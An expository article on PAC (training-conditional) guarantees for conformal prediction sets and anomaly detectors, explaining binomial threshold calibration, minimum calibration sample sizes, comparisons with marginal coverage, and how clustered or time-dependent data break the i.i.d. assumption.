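# PAC guarantees for prediction sets and anomaly detectors: what they assume and where they fail

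## What a PAC guarantee promises

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee is a statistical limit on how often a machine-learning system will err on future cases. It applies to systems that make decisions by comparing a number with a cut-off, such as a classifier that returns a set of possible answers instead of one, or an anomaly detector that flags inputs unlike normal data. The developer uses a sample of labelled cases to choose the cut-off. The guarantee then limits the error rate on new cases from the same source, with a stated chance that the sample was unlucky and the limit fails. The guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy or internal structure, so it is useful for deep neural networks, whose own confidence estimates are unreliable even on data that resemble the training data, as Park, Matni and colleagues (2020) point out in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural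 Networks via Calibrated Prediction*.

### From a score to a set of diagnoses

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into nine types, two of which point to colorectal cancer. The classifier returns a prediction set, which is a set of possible answers, where an ordinary classifier would name only the most probable type. For one image, the set held two types, normal colon mucosa (the correct one) and cancer-associated stroma. The set shows a pathologist which types remain possible, and its size indicates how uncertain the model is.

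For every image, such a network gives each of the nine types a score, usually an estimated probability. The prediction set contains every type whose score reaches a threshold. Suppose that normal mucosa scores 0.60, stroma 0.31, muscle 0.06, and the other six types share the remaining 0.03. A threshold of 0.10 yields a set of two types, and a threshold of 0.05 yields a set of three. Lowering the threshold can only add types to a set, so sets miss the true type less often but become less specific.

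The developer chooses the threshold using a calibration set of labelled images that were not used in training and are reserved for this purpose. Training images are unsuitable because a deep network fits them so closely that its scores on them are too favourable. The developer uses a counting rule to pick a threshold that few of the true types' scores in the calibration set fall below.

Coverage is the share of future images whose true type is in the prediction set, and miscoverage is the remaining share. The user sets two tolerances in advance. The error level ε is the largest miscoverage the user will accept, say 10%. The failure probability δ is the largest acceptable chance of drawing a calibration set that yields miscoverage above ε, say 5%.

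An anomaly detector has the same parts. Its score measures how unusual an input looks, and it flags inputs that score above its threshold. The error that ε limits may be, for instance, the share of normal inputs that the detector flags.

### A probability within a probability

Write C(x) for the prediction set that the calibrated classifier returns for an image x, and y for the true type. The guarantee then has this form:

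P over calibration sets [ P over new cases ( y ∈ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is taken over the next image and its true type, with the calibration set and threshold fixed. It is therefore a single number, the true coverage of the classifier that the hospital runs. Nobody can observe it directly, since that would take an unlimited supply of labelled images.

The outer probability is over the calibration set. If the hospital had collected different images in the same way, its threshold would have been slightly different, and so would its coverage. Suppose a thousand hospitals shared one network and one patient population, and each had its own calibration set of the same size. With ε at 10% and δ at 5%, we should expect at least 950 of them to run a classifier that misses no more than 10% of true types. The rest may do worse, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much worse.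 A hospital cannot tell from its calibration set which group it belongs to. In the name "probably approximately correct", "probably" refers to δ and "approximately correct" to ε.

Both numbers describe long-run frequencies, so results over a short run can be worse without contradicting the guarantee. For example, a classifier whose true miscoverage is exactly 10% will make more than ten errors in the next hundred images about two times in five.

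### The marginal guarantee averages over calibration sets

Conformal prediction is the best-known method for building prediction sets. Its most common version, split conformal prediction, uses the same ingredients: a trained model, a score, a held-out calibration set and a threshold. Its usual guarantee, however, contains only one probability. A new case falls inside its prediction set with probability at least 1 − ε, taken jointly over the random calibration set and the new case. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, writes this probability as an average over inputs and calibration sets. Statisticians call it marginal coverage. A hospital that calibrates once uses a single calibration set, but the guarantee averages over all the sets it could have drawn.

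A predictor can meet its coverage target on average and still have no coverage for some users. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the worst case, in which a fraction ε of all samples produce a predictor that is always wrong and the rest produce one that is always right. The average coverage is exactly 1 − ε, so the marginal guarantee holds. They prove that some learning algorithms come close to this extreme, even with large samples, when used with full conformal prediction, a variant that holds no data back and refits the model for every candidate answer. Split conformal prediction avoids the problem because a held-out calibration set of reasonable size keeps the coverage near its target for most draws.

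Coverage still varies widely between calibration sets when the sets are small. Kladny and colleagues calibrated their tissue classifier many times on separate sets of ten images, with a coverage target of 90%. The average coverage was above 90%, as the theory requires, but 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images per set, none did.

A short calculation reproduces the 19%. With ten images and a 90% target, split conformal prediction sets the threshold at the lowest of the ten true-type scores. Coverage then drops below 85% whenever none of the ten images comes from the hardest 15% of cases, those whose true type scores lowest. The chance of that is 0.85^10, or just under 20%. By the same arithmetic, all ten images miss the hardest 26% of cases with a probability of about 5%, so the strongest PAC guarantee the user can claim at δ = 5% is 74% coverage, compared with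 a marginal guarantee of 90% for the same threshold.

Kladny and colleagues argue that clinics are especially exposed to this gap. A clinic trains a model, calibrates it once on whatever labelled cases it has, and then applies it to many patients. The marginal guarantee instead assumes a fresh calibration set before each round of use. Kladny and colleagues exempt PAC prediction sets from this criticism, but add that guarantees for a single calibration set become informative only when that set is large. The ten-image case supports this, but it is hard to count it against the PAC guarantee, because ten images carry little information about a 10% error rate and the PAC figure, unlike the marginal one, reflects that.

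Each guarantee implies a weaker version of the other. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, shows that a PAC guarantee with ε and δ always brings a marginal guarantee with error level ε + δ − εδ. The reasoning is simple: at worst the predictor errs every time after a bad calibration draw, which has probability δ, and errs at rate ε after all the others. For 10% and 5% this comes to 14.5%. In the opposite direction, Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, the later version of a 2012 conference paper, shows that split conformal sets with a marginal error level of ε also satisfy a PAC guarantee at the somewhat higher level

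ε + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of calibration cases. With 999 cases, a marginal level of 5% and δ = 5%, the PAC level is about 8.9%. The difference shrinks as n grows, so the choice between the two guarantees has most weight where labelled data are scarce.

### Independent draws and exchangeable data

Every guarantee of this kind assumes something about how the calibration cases relate to future cases. The stronger assumption is that they are all independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning independent draws from one fixed distribution. Repeated rolls of one die are i.i.d. because the die stays the same and no roll affects another.

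Data are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Every i.i.d. sample is exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be i.i.d. Vovk's experiment on a fixed collection of 4,601 emails, some of them spam, is an example. He shuffled the emails and split them into 2,602 for training, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The shuffle made every order equally likely, so the data were exchangeable. They were not independent, because each spam message in the calibration set left one fewer for the test set.

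The marginal guarantee of conformal prediction needs only exchangeability. Vovk states the PAC guarantee for i.i.d. data.

### From tolerance limits to deep networks

The two-layer statement is older than machine learning. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks asked how many items one must sample from a population so that, with a chosen probability, the smallest and largest sampled values enclose a chosen share of the population. *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes* describes how to solve his equation for the sample size. Statisticians called the resulting ranges tolerance limits, or tolerance regions for several variables. The method works for any continuous population because it uses only the rank order of the sampled values. According to *Conditional predictive inference for stable algorithms* (2018), Wilks, Abraham Wald and John Tukey had extended such methods to several variables by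 1947.

These statisticians already distinguished the average statement from the two-layer statement. In *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*, a 1952 report of the US National Bureau of Standards, Proschan describes an engineer who measures the voltage of 30 batteries from a production line. If voltages follow a normal distribution, the engineer can compute limits, here 5.65 and 9.39 volts, that will on average contain 95% of all batteries from the line. The engineer can also compute limits that will, with 95% confidence, contain at least 80% of the batteries. The first pair of limits has a marginal guarantee, and the second has a PAC guarantee with ε at 20% and δ at 5%.

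The computer scientist Leslie Valiant arrived at a similar structure from the theory of learning. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), he called a class of concepts learnable if an algorithm can, in a feasible number of steps and with high probability, find a rule that errs on only a small fraction of cases. He used one parameter for both the probability of failure and the error rate to keep the statement simple, and remarked that two would be more precise. He illustrated the idea with an urn that holds a great many marbles of a known number of types. By his bound, if there are ten types, 2,921 draws are enough to give a probability above 99% that the types drawn account for at least 99% of the marbles, however common or rare each type is.

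Valiant studied how to learn a whole rule. Constructing a prediction set involves much less, because the model is already fixed and only the threshold has to be chosen. Vovk made the link to Wilks explicit. Split conformal prediction amounts to finding a Wilks tolerance limit for the scores of the calibration cases, and the prediction set contains the labels whose scores fall within that limit. The calculation with ten tissue images is a one-sided example. Park and colleagues brought the guarantee to deep networks with an algorithm that looks for the smallest prediction sets compatible with the chosen ε and δ. They tested it on photographs, object tracking in video and a model of a simulated robot's motion. By their own account, their bound can be shown with some work to be equivalent to Vovk's, and they add an efficient procedure and a suitable score.

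Because several fields contributed, the same guarantee has several names. Hulsman uses "tolerance region" and gives "training conditional validity" and "PAC coverage" as equivalents.

### Set size, single cases and other data

A classifier that returned all nine tissue types for every image would have perfect coverage and satisfy the guarantee, but it would be useless. Calibration gives valid sets for any model, but the sets are large when the model's scores are poor. Park and colleagues aim for small sets within the limit set by ε and δ. Anyone comparing two systems with the same guarantee therefore has to look at the sizes of their sets.

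The guarantee also does not apply to each individual patient. Coverage is measured over all future patients, so high coverage on easy cases can make up for low coverage on hard ones. Similarly, if a self-driving car avoids every path in its prediction set for a pedestrian, the error level is an average over pedestrians and street scenes, and a particular crossing may be harder than most. Vovk proves that no method can guarantee 90% coverage on every single input for all distributions and still give useful predictions, if the inputs are so varied that an exact repeat has probability zero, as with images. With nine tissue types, a classifier that met this requirement would have to return sets of at least 8.1 types on average. When the answer is a number, the prediction intervals would usually be infinitely long.

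Average coverage implies little about single inputs. Colombo derives a bound from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can lie far above its mean. If the average coverage is 90%, then at least 80% of inputs have a coverage of 50% or better. For 90% of inputs, the bound guarantees only that coverage is at least zero. A tenth of all images could therefore have prediction sets that never contain the true type, and these images could all come from one group of patients.

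Finally, ε and δ apply only to the population that supplied the calibration set. Park and colleagues assume that test data follow the same distribution as the training data, and they explicitly exclude inputs designed to fool the network. A threshold calibrated on one hospital's images carries no guarantee at another hospital whose scanner or staining method produces different images, however small ε and δ are.

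## How calibration data set the threshold

To calibrate the tissue classifier, the developer must decide how many calibration images may have their true type left out of the prediction set. For an error level of 5%, the algorithm that Park and colleagues use permits misses on fewer than 5% of the calibration images. It does so because these images are a random sample, and if the sample has unusually few hard images, a threshold that misses 5% of them could miss more than 5% of new images. The binomial distribution determines how many fewer misses the algorithm permits.

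### Counting the permitted misses

Calibration takes four steps.

1. Run the trained model on the n calibration cases and record the score that it gives to each true answer. The scores of wrong answers play no part.
2. Find k, the permitted number of misses. It is the largest whole number for which a Binomial(n, ε) variable is at most k with probability at most δ.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at score number k + 1, so that at most k true answers fall below it.
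4. For each future input, return every answer whose score reaches the threshold.

A Binomial(n, ε) variable is the number of misses in n independent cases when each case has probability ε of being a miss. The condition in step 2 is therefore

Σ (n choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summed from i = 0 to k

A computer finds k by adding terms until the sum passes δ. Step 3 then sets the tightest threshold that k allows. For an anomaly detector, the developer counts normal inputs above the threshold instead of true answers below it.

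With 1,000 calibration images and ε and δ both at 5%, a true miscoverage of exactly 5% would produce 50 misses on average. It would produce 38 or fewer with probability 4.3%, and 39 or fewer with probability 6.0%. Only the first probability is within δ, so k is 38 and the threshold is the 39th lowest score. The classifier then misses 3.8% of the calibration images, which leaves a margin of 1.2 percentage points against an unlucky sample.

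The value of k depends only on n, ε and δ, so the developer can compute it before seeing any score. The guarantee relies on k being chosen without using the scores. If a developer tries several error levels and keeps the one that gives the most attractive sets, k depends on the calibration scores and the calculation no longer applies.

### Why one binomial tail is enough

The developer uses the calibration scores both to choose the threshold and to estimate the error rate. Reusing data this way usually makes the estimate too optimistic, but no correction is needed here because raising the threshold can only add misses.

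Let q be the score below which exactly a fraction ε of the true answers in the population fall. The value of q is unknown, but it is fixed and does not depend on the calibration sample.

A threshold misses every true answer that scores below it. Miscoverage therefore exceeds ε exactly when the threshold lies above q.

The threshold is calibration score number k + 1. If it lies above q, then at most k calibration scores lie below q.

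Each calibration case independently has probability ε of scoring below q, so the number of cases that do follows a Binomial(n, ε) distribution. The developer chose k so that the probability of k or fewer such cases is at most δ.

The threshold is therefore bad only if the sample contains too few cases from the hardest ε of the population. The binomial tail gives the probability of this. The argument assumes that scores vary continuously, so that ties have probability zero, but Vovk proves that the guarantee also holds with ties.

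### The ordinary conformal threshold falls short about half the time

Split conformal prediction follows the same steps with a larger k. It sets the threshold at the score whose rank, counting from the lowest, is ε(n + 1) rounded down. With 1,000 images and ε at 5%, the threshold is the 50th lowest score, which allows 49 misses instead of 38.

The coverage that results from either threshold follows a known distribution. Replace each calibration score by the share of the population's true answers that score lower. Whatever the model, these shares behave like n independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The true miscoverage is the share that belongs to the threshold, so it is the (k + 1)th smallest of n uniform draws. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) uses this argument to show that coverage follows a Beta distribution, a family of distributions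 on the interval from 0 to 1. In the present notation:

miscoverage ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k), with mean (k + 1)/(n + 1)

The probability that this variable exceeds ε equals the binomial sum in step 2.

For the ordinary threshold, the mean miscoverage is 50/1001, just under 5%, as the marginal guarantee requires. But the true miscoverage exceeds 5% for 48% of calibration samples. The PAC threshold has a mean miscoverage of 3.9% and exceeds 5% for 4.3% of samples. Meeting the stronger guarantee therefore lowers average miscoverage by about one percentage point, which requires larger sets. A user who keeps the ordinary threshold can still claim a PAC guarantee at δ = 5%, but only for an error level of about 6.2%.

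When the coverage target is 90%, just under 20% of calibration sets with ten cases yield coverage below 85%, compared with about 5.5% of sets with 100 cases. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, point out that engineers can run short of calibration data even when their total dataset is large. For example, an engineer who predicts stress on an aircraft may want a separate error estimate for each region of the surface, and some regions contribute few simulated cases. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose a PAC-type guarantee for such cases.

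*Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the Beta distribution to pick the threshold rank that gives a PAC guarantee. A variant of this guarantee applies to the observed coverage over the next m cases instead of the true coverage. An operator who will be judged on next month's results may prefer this variant, though it must also allow for chance variation in those m cases.

The same extra randomness affects every experiment that measures coverage. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) notes that finite samples matter twice, when the calibration set determines the true coverage and when a test set estimates it. Measured coverage therefore follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which is wider than the distribution of true coverage. According to *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), the effect of the test set becomes negligible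 at about a million test cases. With 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 test cases and the PAC threshold above, the measured error exceeds 5% in about 10% of experiments, while the true error exceeds 5% in only 4.3%.

Vovk's spam experiment shows the combined variation. He split the emails at random eight times, each time using an ordinary conformal threshold at 5%. The measured error ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% and exceeded 5% in six of the eight splits. The splits share data, so they are not independent trials. Vovk concluded from confidence intervals for the true error rates that the runs did not grossly violate the guarantee for single calibration sets.

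### The smallest usable calibration set

The strictest rule permits no misses and sets the threshold at the lowest score in the calibration set. With k = 0, the binomial sum has a single term, (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the smallest sample that supports the guarantee is

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

When ε and δ are both 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so a developer needs at least 59 calibration cases. With only 58, the developer cannot certify any threshold from the data and would have to return every possible answer. The table gives the minimum for other tolerances.

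| Error level ε | Cases needed at δ = 5% | Cases needed at δ = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 225 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,146 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 11,508 |
| one in a million | 2,995,731 | 11,512,920 |

At δ = 5%, the minimum number of independent labelled cases is close to 3/ε, however accurate the model is. An error level ε of one in a million therefore needs about three million cases. Dividing ε by ten multiplies the required data by ten, whereas reducing δ from 5% to 0.001%, which raises the confidence from 95% to 99.999%, multiplies it by less than four.

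The minimum number of calibration cases is enough for a guarantee, but it makes the prediction sets larger than necessary. With 59 cases, the worst-scored image alone sets the threshold for all future patients, and the average miscoverage is 1/60, or 1.7%, far below the permitted 5%. More calibration data bring the average closer to 5%, which lets the sets shrink. The average is 3.9% with 1,000 cases and about 4.6% with 10,000.

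### Looser bounds permit fewer misses

Hoeffding's inequality or the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) bound can replace the exact binomial sum. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. It gives the simple square-root formula in Vovk's first result, but it doesn't account for how rare the misses are, and rare events vary less in number than common ones. The VC bound, from statistical learning theory, holds for every possible threshold at once, although the proof only requires a bound at the fixed score q. The table compares these bounds for ε and δ at 5%, with the VC bound in the form that Park and colleagues use.

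| Bound | Permitted misses in 1,000 cases | Smallest usable calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 38 | 59 |
| Hoeffding | 11 | 600 |
| VC | no valid threshold | about 5,900 |

All three bounds are valid, but the looser ones make the sets larger or the guarantee unobtainable. For Vovk's spam filter, with the same threshold, Hoeffding's bound gives a PAC level of 8.9%, an intermediate formula that Vovk mentions for small ε gives 7.3%, and the exact binomial calculation gives 6.2%. Since a computer evaluates the binomial sum almost instantly, the looser formulas are useful mainly for rough estimates.

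The exact count can be calculated because calibration adjusts a single number. Control engineers have a related method, scenario optimisation, which finds the smallest set that contains all but k of the sampled outcomes. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) compare it with conformal prediction for estimating which states a system can reach. When the set has one adjustable parameter, the condition they quote for scenario optimisation reduces to the binomial sum in step 2. With two parameters, the permitted misses in the 1,000-case example fall from 38 to 29. Park and colleagues keep the number of parameters set by calibration as small as possible, and fit the millions of network weights on a training set that carries no guarantee.

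### The Clopper-Pearson bound answers a related question

Step 2 is closely related to the exact confidence interval for a proportion that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The one-sided version of that interval gives an upper limit on the error rate of a fixed system that made k errors in n independent trials. The limit is the largest error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability at least δ. At δ = 5%, 38 errors in 1,000 trials give an upper limit of 4.95%, and 39 errors give 5.06%. The largest count whose limit stays within 5% is therefore 38, the same k as before.

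Calibrating a prediction set uses the same arithmetic as testing a system with a fixed threshold, but the random quantity is the threshold rather than the number of errors. Someone calibrating the set chooses the number of misses in advance, then learns the threshold from the data.

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that confusing the two has produced invalid safety claims for control systems. They criticise three 2024 papers that used PAC conformal guarantees to certify how often a robot or other controlled system stays safe. Their counterexample uses only two calibration runs, each either safe or unsafe.

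Suppose a controller is unsafe in 60% of runs. An engineer calibrates a predictor on two runs, giving unsafe runs the worse score and permitting one miss. If at least one run is safe, which happens in 64% of calibrations, the predictor returns the set "safe" and is correct only 40% of the time. If both are unsafe, which happens in the other 36%, it returns "safe or unsafe" and is always correct. The theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 50% with probability at least 25%. This guarantee holds because the predictor meets that error level in 36% of calibrations.

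The theorem holds here only because the predictor returns the uninformative set often enough. More than half of this controller's runs are unsafe, so an engineer who gets the answer "safe" and concludes, with 25% confidence, that at most half are unsafe will always be wrong. Coppola and Mazo recommend ordinary binomial intervals for estimating a failure rate, but they do not dispute using calibration for prediction sets.

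Dietrich and colleagues repeat one of these criticisms. Lin and Bansal, in one of the three papers, had counted the violations first and then used the count to set the conformal error level. Dietrich and colleagues correct this by making the conformal guarantee hold for every possible count at once, which means dividing δ among n + 1 possibilities. This loosens the upper limit. By their formula, 38 violations in 1,000 runs support a limit of about 6.7%, whereas simply testing the fixed system on the same runs gives 4.95%.

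### Experiments on photographs, video and a simulated robot

Park and colleagues tested the binomial rule on three main tasks with ε at 1% and δ at one in 100,000. The first was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 20,000 images for calibration. At these tolerances the rule permits 142 misses, or 0.71%. The measured error was 0.66% for the network AlexNet and 0.61% for GoogLeNet. Both figures are well below 1%, as expected, because the threshold is set for about 0.7% error to make failure so improbable. The VC bound produced no valid threshold because its margin for 20,000 images is 3.5 percentage points, more than three times the permitted error.

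More accurate networks produced smaller sets. AlexNet, whose top guess was wrong for 47.83% of test images, had the largest sets, followed by GoogLeNet (29.41%) and ResNet (21.34%). ResNet's sets were much larger for images it misclassified than for images it classified correctly, so set size indicated difficulty. Tightening ε enlarged the sets far more than tightening δ did.

For comparison, Park and colleagues also built sets without a calibrated threshold, by adding the most probable answers until their estimated probabilities summed to 99%. If the network's probabilities were correct, these sets would contain the true answer 99% of the time. The sets' measured error was above 1% on both ImageNet and the robot task. The lowest error, on ImageNet with adjusted probabilities, was close to 1%, but those sets were much larger than the ones from the binomial rule.

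The second task was to follow one object through a video. The network received the previous frame, the object's previous bounding box and the current frame, and predicted the four coordinates of the new box and their uncertainty. The data came from 99 video sequences, which the researchers divided at random between training, calibration and testing. Each pair of adjacent frames counted as one case. A prediction set was an ellipsoid of possible boxes, which the researchers displayed as a single larger box that should contain the true one. They used 5,000 cases to set the threshold, which were too few for the VC bound.

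The third task used the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot that is a standard test for reinforcement learning. A network predicted the robot's state over 20 time steps, and the set had to contain the whole path. Calibration used 5,000 simulated runs, for which the rule permits only 22 misses, or 0.44%. Because this sample was smaller than the ImageNet one, it needed a wider margin. Errors accumulate along a path, so the researchers summed the predicted variances of successive steps instead of using each step's variance alone, which made the sets smaller. Adjusting the network's probabilities shrank them further, especially the largest ones.

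Park and colleagues had to relax the tolerances for smaller datasets. On heart arrhythmia records, with 90 calibration cases, ε at 10% and δ at 5%, the measured error was 4.35%. On a dataset of car evaluations, with 345 cases and ε at 5%, it was 1.72%. Two regression datasets, on car fuel consumption and student grades, had 70 and 100 calibration cases, with ε at 10% and δ at 5%. One gave an error of 5.97% and the other 12.5%, above the permitted 10%, though the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about which was which. Park and colleagues attribute the excess to the rather large δ. Chance in the test set could also explain it, since a measured error of 12.5% on a small test set does not establish that the true error is above 10%.

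### Why a poor score gives valid but useless sets

The proof uses only the order of the calibration scores, so it holds even for a score that contains no information. If the tissue classifier gave each of the nine types a random number between 0 and 1, the 39th lowest score of a true type among 1,000 calibration images would be about 0.039. Each type, right or wrong, would have about a 96% chance of reaching that threshold. The sets would satisfy the PAC guarantee but contain an average of 8.6 of the nine types.

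An accurate model can have the same problem if it is very confident when it is wrong. A classifier might score the true type above 0.9 in 94% of images and below 0.001 in the other 6%. At an error level of 5%, the threshold must be low enough to include the true type in some of the badly scored 6%, so it falls below 0.001. Every image's set then includes all the types that score above the threshold, even when the classifier is right. At an error level of 10%, the threshold would lie above 0.9, and each set would contain at most one type. Set size therefore depends on how the model scores its hardest cases, which average accuracy hardly measures.

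Park and colleagues try to improve the score before calibration by temperature scaling, which uses one parameter to make all of a network's probabilities more or less extreme. This preserves the order of the labels for each image, but it can change how labels for different images compare. In their example, a network gives three labels probabilities of 1/3 each for one image, and 3/4, 1/4 and 0 for a second. Any threshold low enough to admit the second label for the second image also admits all three labels for the first. After strong flattening, the second image's probabilities are close to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so a threshold of 2/5 admits its two plausible labels and none for the first image.

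Temperature scaling made the prediction sets smaller for AlexNet but larger for GoogLeNet, so scores are worth comparing with and without it. Park and colleagues fitted its extra parameter on a second training set. If they had used the calibration images, the scores would have depended on the same data as the threshold, and the cut-off q in the proof would no longer have been fixed in advance.

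## What the calibration sample must satisfy

The binomial rule assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases, and that the developer fixed the model before looking at them. Calibration sets often break one of these conditions because cases arrive in clusters or developers reuse the same data. An attacker can also break them deliberately. Some of these problems can be corrected exactly, usually with a smaller k or a correct count of n, while others leave only an approximate guarantee or none.

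### One hospital drawn at random

The marginal guarantee follows from symmetry and does not require independence. If the n calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable and no true-answer scores tie, the next case's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The predictor misses that case exactly when its score has one of the k + 1 lowest ranks, so the probability of a miss is (k + 1)/(n + 1).

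The binomial argument relies on the number of calibration cases that score below q, the cut-off for the hardest ε of the population. This number has a binomial distribution only if each case falls below q independently of the others. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms*, note that research on PAC-type guarantees assumes i.i.d. data, whose sample averages settle close to the population values. Averages of exchangeable data may not settle close to those values.

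Suppose that a developer draws one hospital at random and collects all 1,000 calibration images there. On the scanners at nine in ten hospitals, the network scores every true tissue type above 0.5. On the scanners at the rest, it scores every true type below 0.5. The images are exchangeable, since reordering them would not change their joint distribution, but they are not independent, because one can tell from the first image which kind of scanner produced the others.

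With ε and δ at 5%, the developer sets the threshold at the 39th lowest score. In 90% of draws, the hospital has a good scanner and the threshold is above 0.5. The classifier then misses about 4% of images at that hospital, as intended, but it also misses every image at the hospitals with poor scanners. If all hospitals have the same number of patients, miscoverage across them is about 13.5%, so it exceeds the 5% limit in 90% of draws. More images from the same hospital would not help, because none of them would score below q.

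The images within the chosen hospital are i.i.d., so the PAC guarantee holds there, with that hospital's q, but it doesn't extend to other hospitals. The marginal guarantee is also limited to that hospital, because an image from a different hospital is not exchangeable with the calibration images. To make a claim about all hospitals, the developer would have to draw a new hospital for each image or treat the hospital as the unit of sampling.

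### Two thousand frames from twenty drives

Clusters within a dataset cause the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, a developer might have 2,000 video frames, 100 from each of 20 drives. If the developer treats the frames as independent, as Park and colleagues did with pairs of frames in their tracking experiment, the binomial rule at ε = δ = 5% permits 83 misses.

Now suppose that the frames of a drive fail together because glare or rain gives them all nearly the same score. The 84th lowest frame score then comes from the worst drive, so that drive alone sets the threshold. Miscoverage exceeds 5% whenever none of the 20 drives comes from the hardest 5% of drives. The probability of this is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, but the developer believes it is below 5%. Setting any threshold at these tolerances requires at least 59 independent drives. With 20 drives and δ = 5%, the lowest error level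 that can be guaranteed is about 14%.

Real frames are rarely so uniform. Survey statisticians approximate the effective sample size of clustered data by

n / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

where b is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two cases in the same cluster. With 100 frames per drive, a correlation of 0.01 already halves the sample, from 2,000 to about 1,000. A correlation of 0.1 leaves 183, and a correlation of 0.3 leaves 65. The formula describes the variance of an average and not the tail of a binomial distribution, so it is a useful warning but does not yield a PAC guarantee.

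A test on the same recordings can hide the problem. If the developer shuffles all frames and splits them at random, every drive supplies both calibration and test frames. The measured error will be close to its target, but it applies only to new frames from the same 20 drives, just as the hospital's threshold was valid only for that hospital.

### Sampling by drive or by patient

Medical data have the same structure when one patient contributes several scans. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) distinguishes predicting for a patient already in the data from predicting for a new one. For a patient already in the data, one valid method is to calibrate on that patient's records alone. Predicting for a new patient is harder because, if any earlier patient contributed several records, the new patient's record is not exchangeable with the pooled data. Two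 records from the same patient resemble each other more than records from different patients do.

The simplest remedy is to calibrate on one randomly drawn record from each patient, which the survey *Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls "subsampling once". If the patients are i.i.d., so are the selected records, and the binomial rule applies with n equal to the number of patients. The guarantee then holds for a random record from a random new patient. A patient with fifty scans counts as much as a patient with one, which may not match a hospital's workload.

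Discarding all but one record wastes data, so other methods keep them all. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) adapts conformal prediction to restore the marginal guarantee despite repeated measurements. It assumes hierarchical exchangeability, meaning the groups are exchangeable with one another and so are the cases within each group. Repeated measurements also show how much the answer varies when the input stays the same. A related method, double conformal, has a finite-sample guarantee under the same assumption but tends to produce larger sets than necessary, according to the survey. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes the somewhat stronger assumption that the cases in a group are independent draws from that group's own distribution.

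These results are marginal. The number of groups still limits a PAC guarantee. A developer can also treat each whole drive as one case and assign it the lowest true-answer score among its frames. With 59 or more independent drives, the binomial rule then limits the share of drives that contain any miss. This is much stronger than limiting the share of frames with a miss, but it requires larger prediction sets. Park and colleagues' robot experiment treated a whole path as one case in this way.

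Sampling by drive assumes that the drives are independent. Twenty drives by one car in one rainy week share their weather and their camera, so the independent unit may be the week rather than the drive. A developer has to judge this from knowledge of how the data were collected, because recordings from a single week contain no evidence about other weeks.

### Spacing and blocks in a continuous recording

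A sensor that runs without interruption produces no natural groups, so methods for such data rely on dependence weakening as observations get further apart in time. The usual measure of this dependence is β(K), the largest possible error in the probability of an event from treating the past and everything more than K steps ahead as independent. A process is β-mixing if β(K) falls to zero as K grows. The methods also generally assume that the process is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time.

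Spacing keeps one calibration point in every K. Replacing the kept points one at a time with independent draws changes the probability of any event by at most β(K) per replacement. If a developer applies the binomial rule to the n/K points that remain, the failure probability is therefore at most

δ + (n/K) β(K)

Wider spacing shrinks the second term but leaves fewer points.

*Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2024) studies spacing for Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the present one. It sets the spacing K to ln(n)/ln(1/λ), where n is the number of data points and λ is the factor by which dependence shrinks at each step. For minute-by-minute exchange rates between the euro and the Swedish krona, the estimated λ was 0.57. With a month of data, or 43,200 points, the formula gives a spacing of about 19 minutes and leaves about 2,270 points.

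They chose K for the marginal guarantee. If β(K) equals λᴷ, that K would add about five percentage points to δ, doubling a failure probability of 5%. A spacing of 38 minutes would add less than one in a million and leave more than 1,100 points. Slower processes need wider spacing. In one of their simulations, a random walk around a ring of 20 positions, λ is about 0.976. Ten thousand points would then need a spacing of about 370, which leaves 27 points, too few for ε = δ = 5%.

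In Zheng and Proutiere's experiments, ordinary split conformal prediction also came close to its target coverage, both in simulations and on exchange rates and French electricity prices. The spaced version had few points left and covered more than necessary. However, these results are averages over many predictions, which can hide the errors that dependence causes with individual calibration sets. In their analysis, the likely error in the threshold grows with the square root of the mixing time, the number of steps before the chain's state barely depends on where it started. Spacing adds no information, so it does not reduce that error, but it produces a sample whose size can be used directly in the binomial rule.

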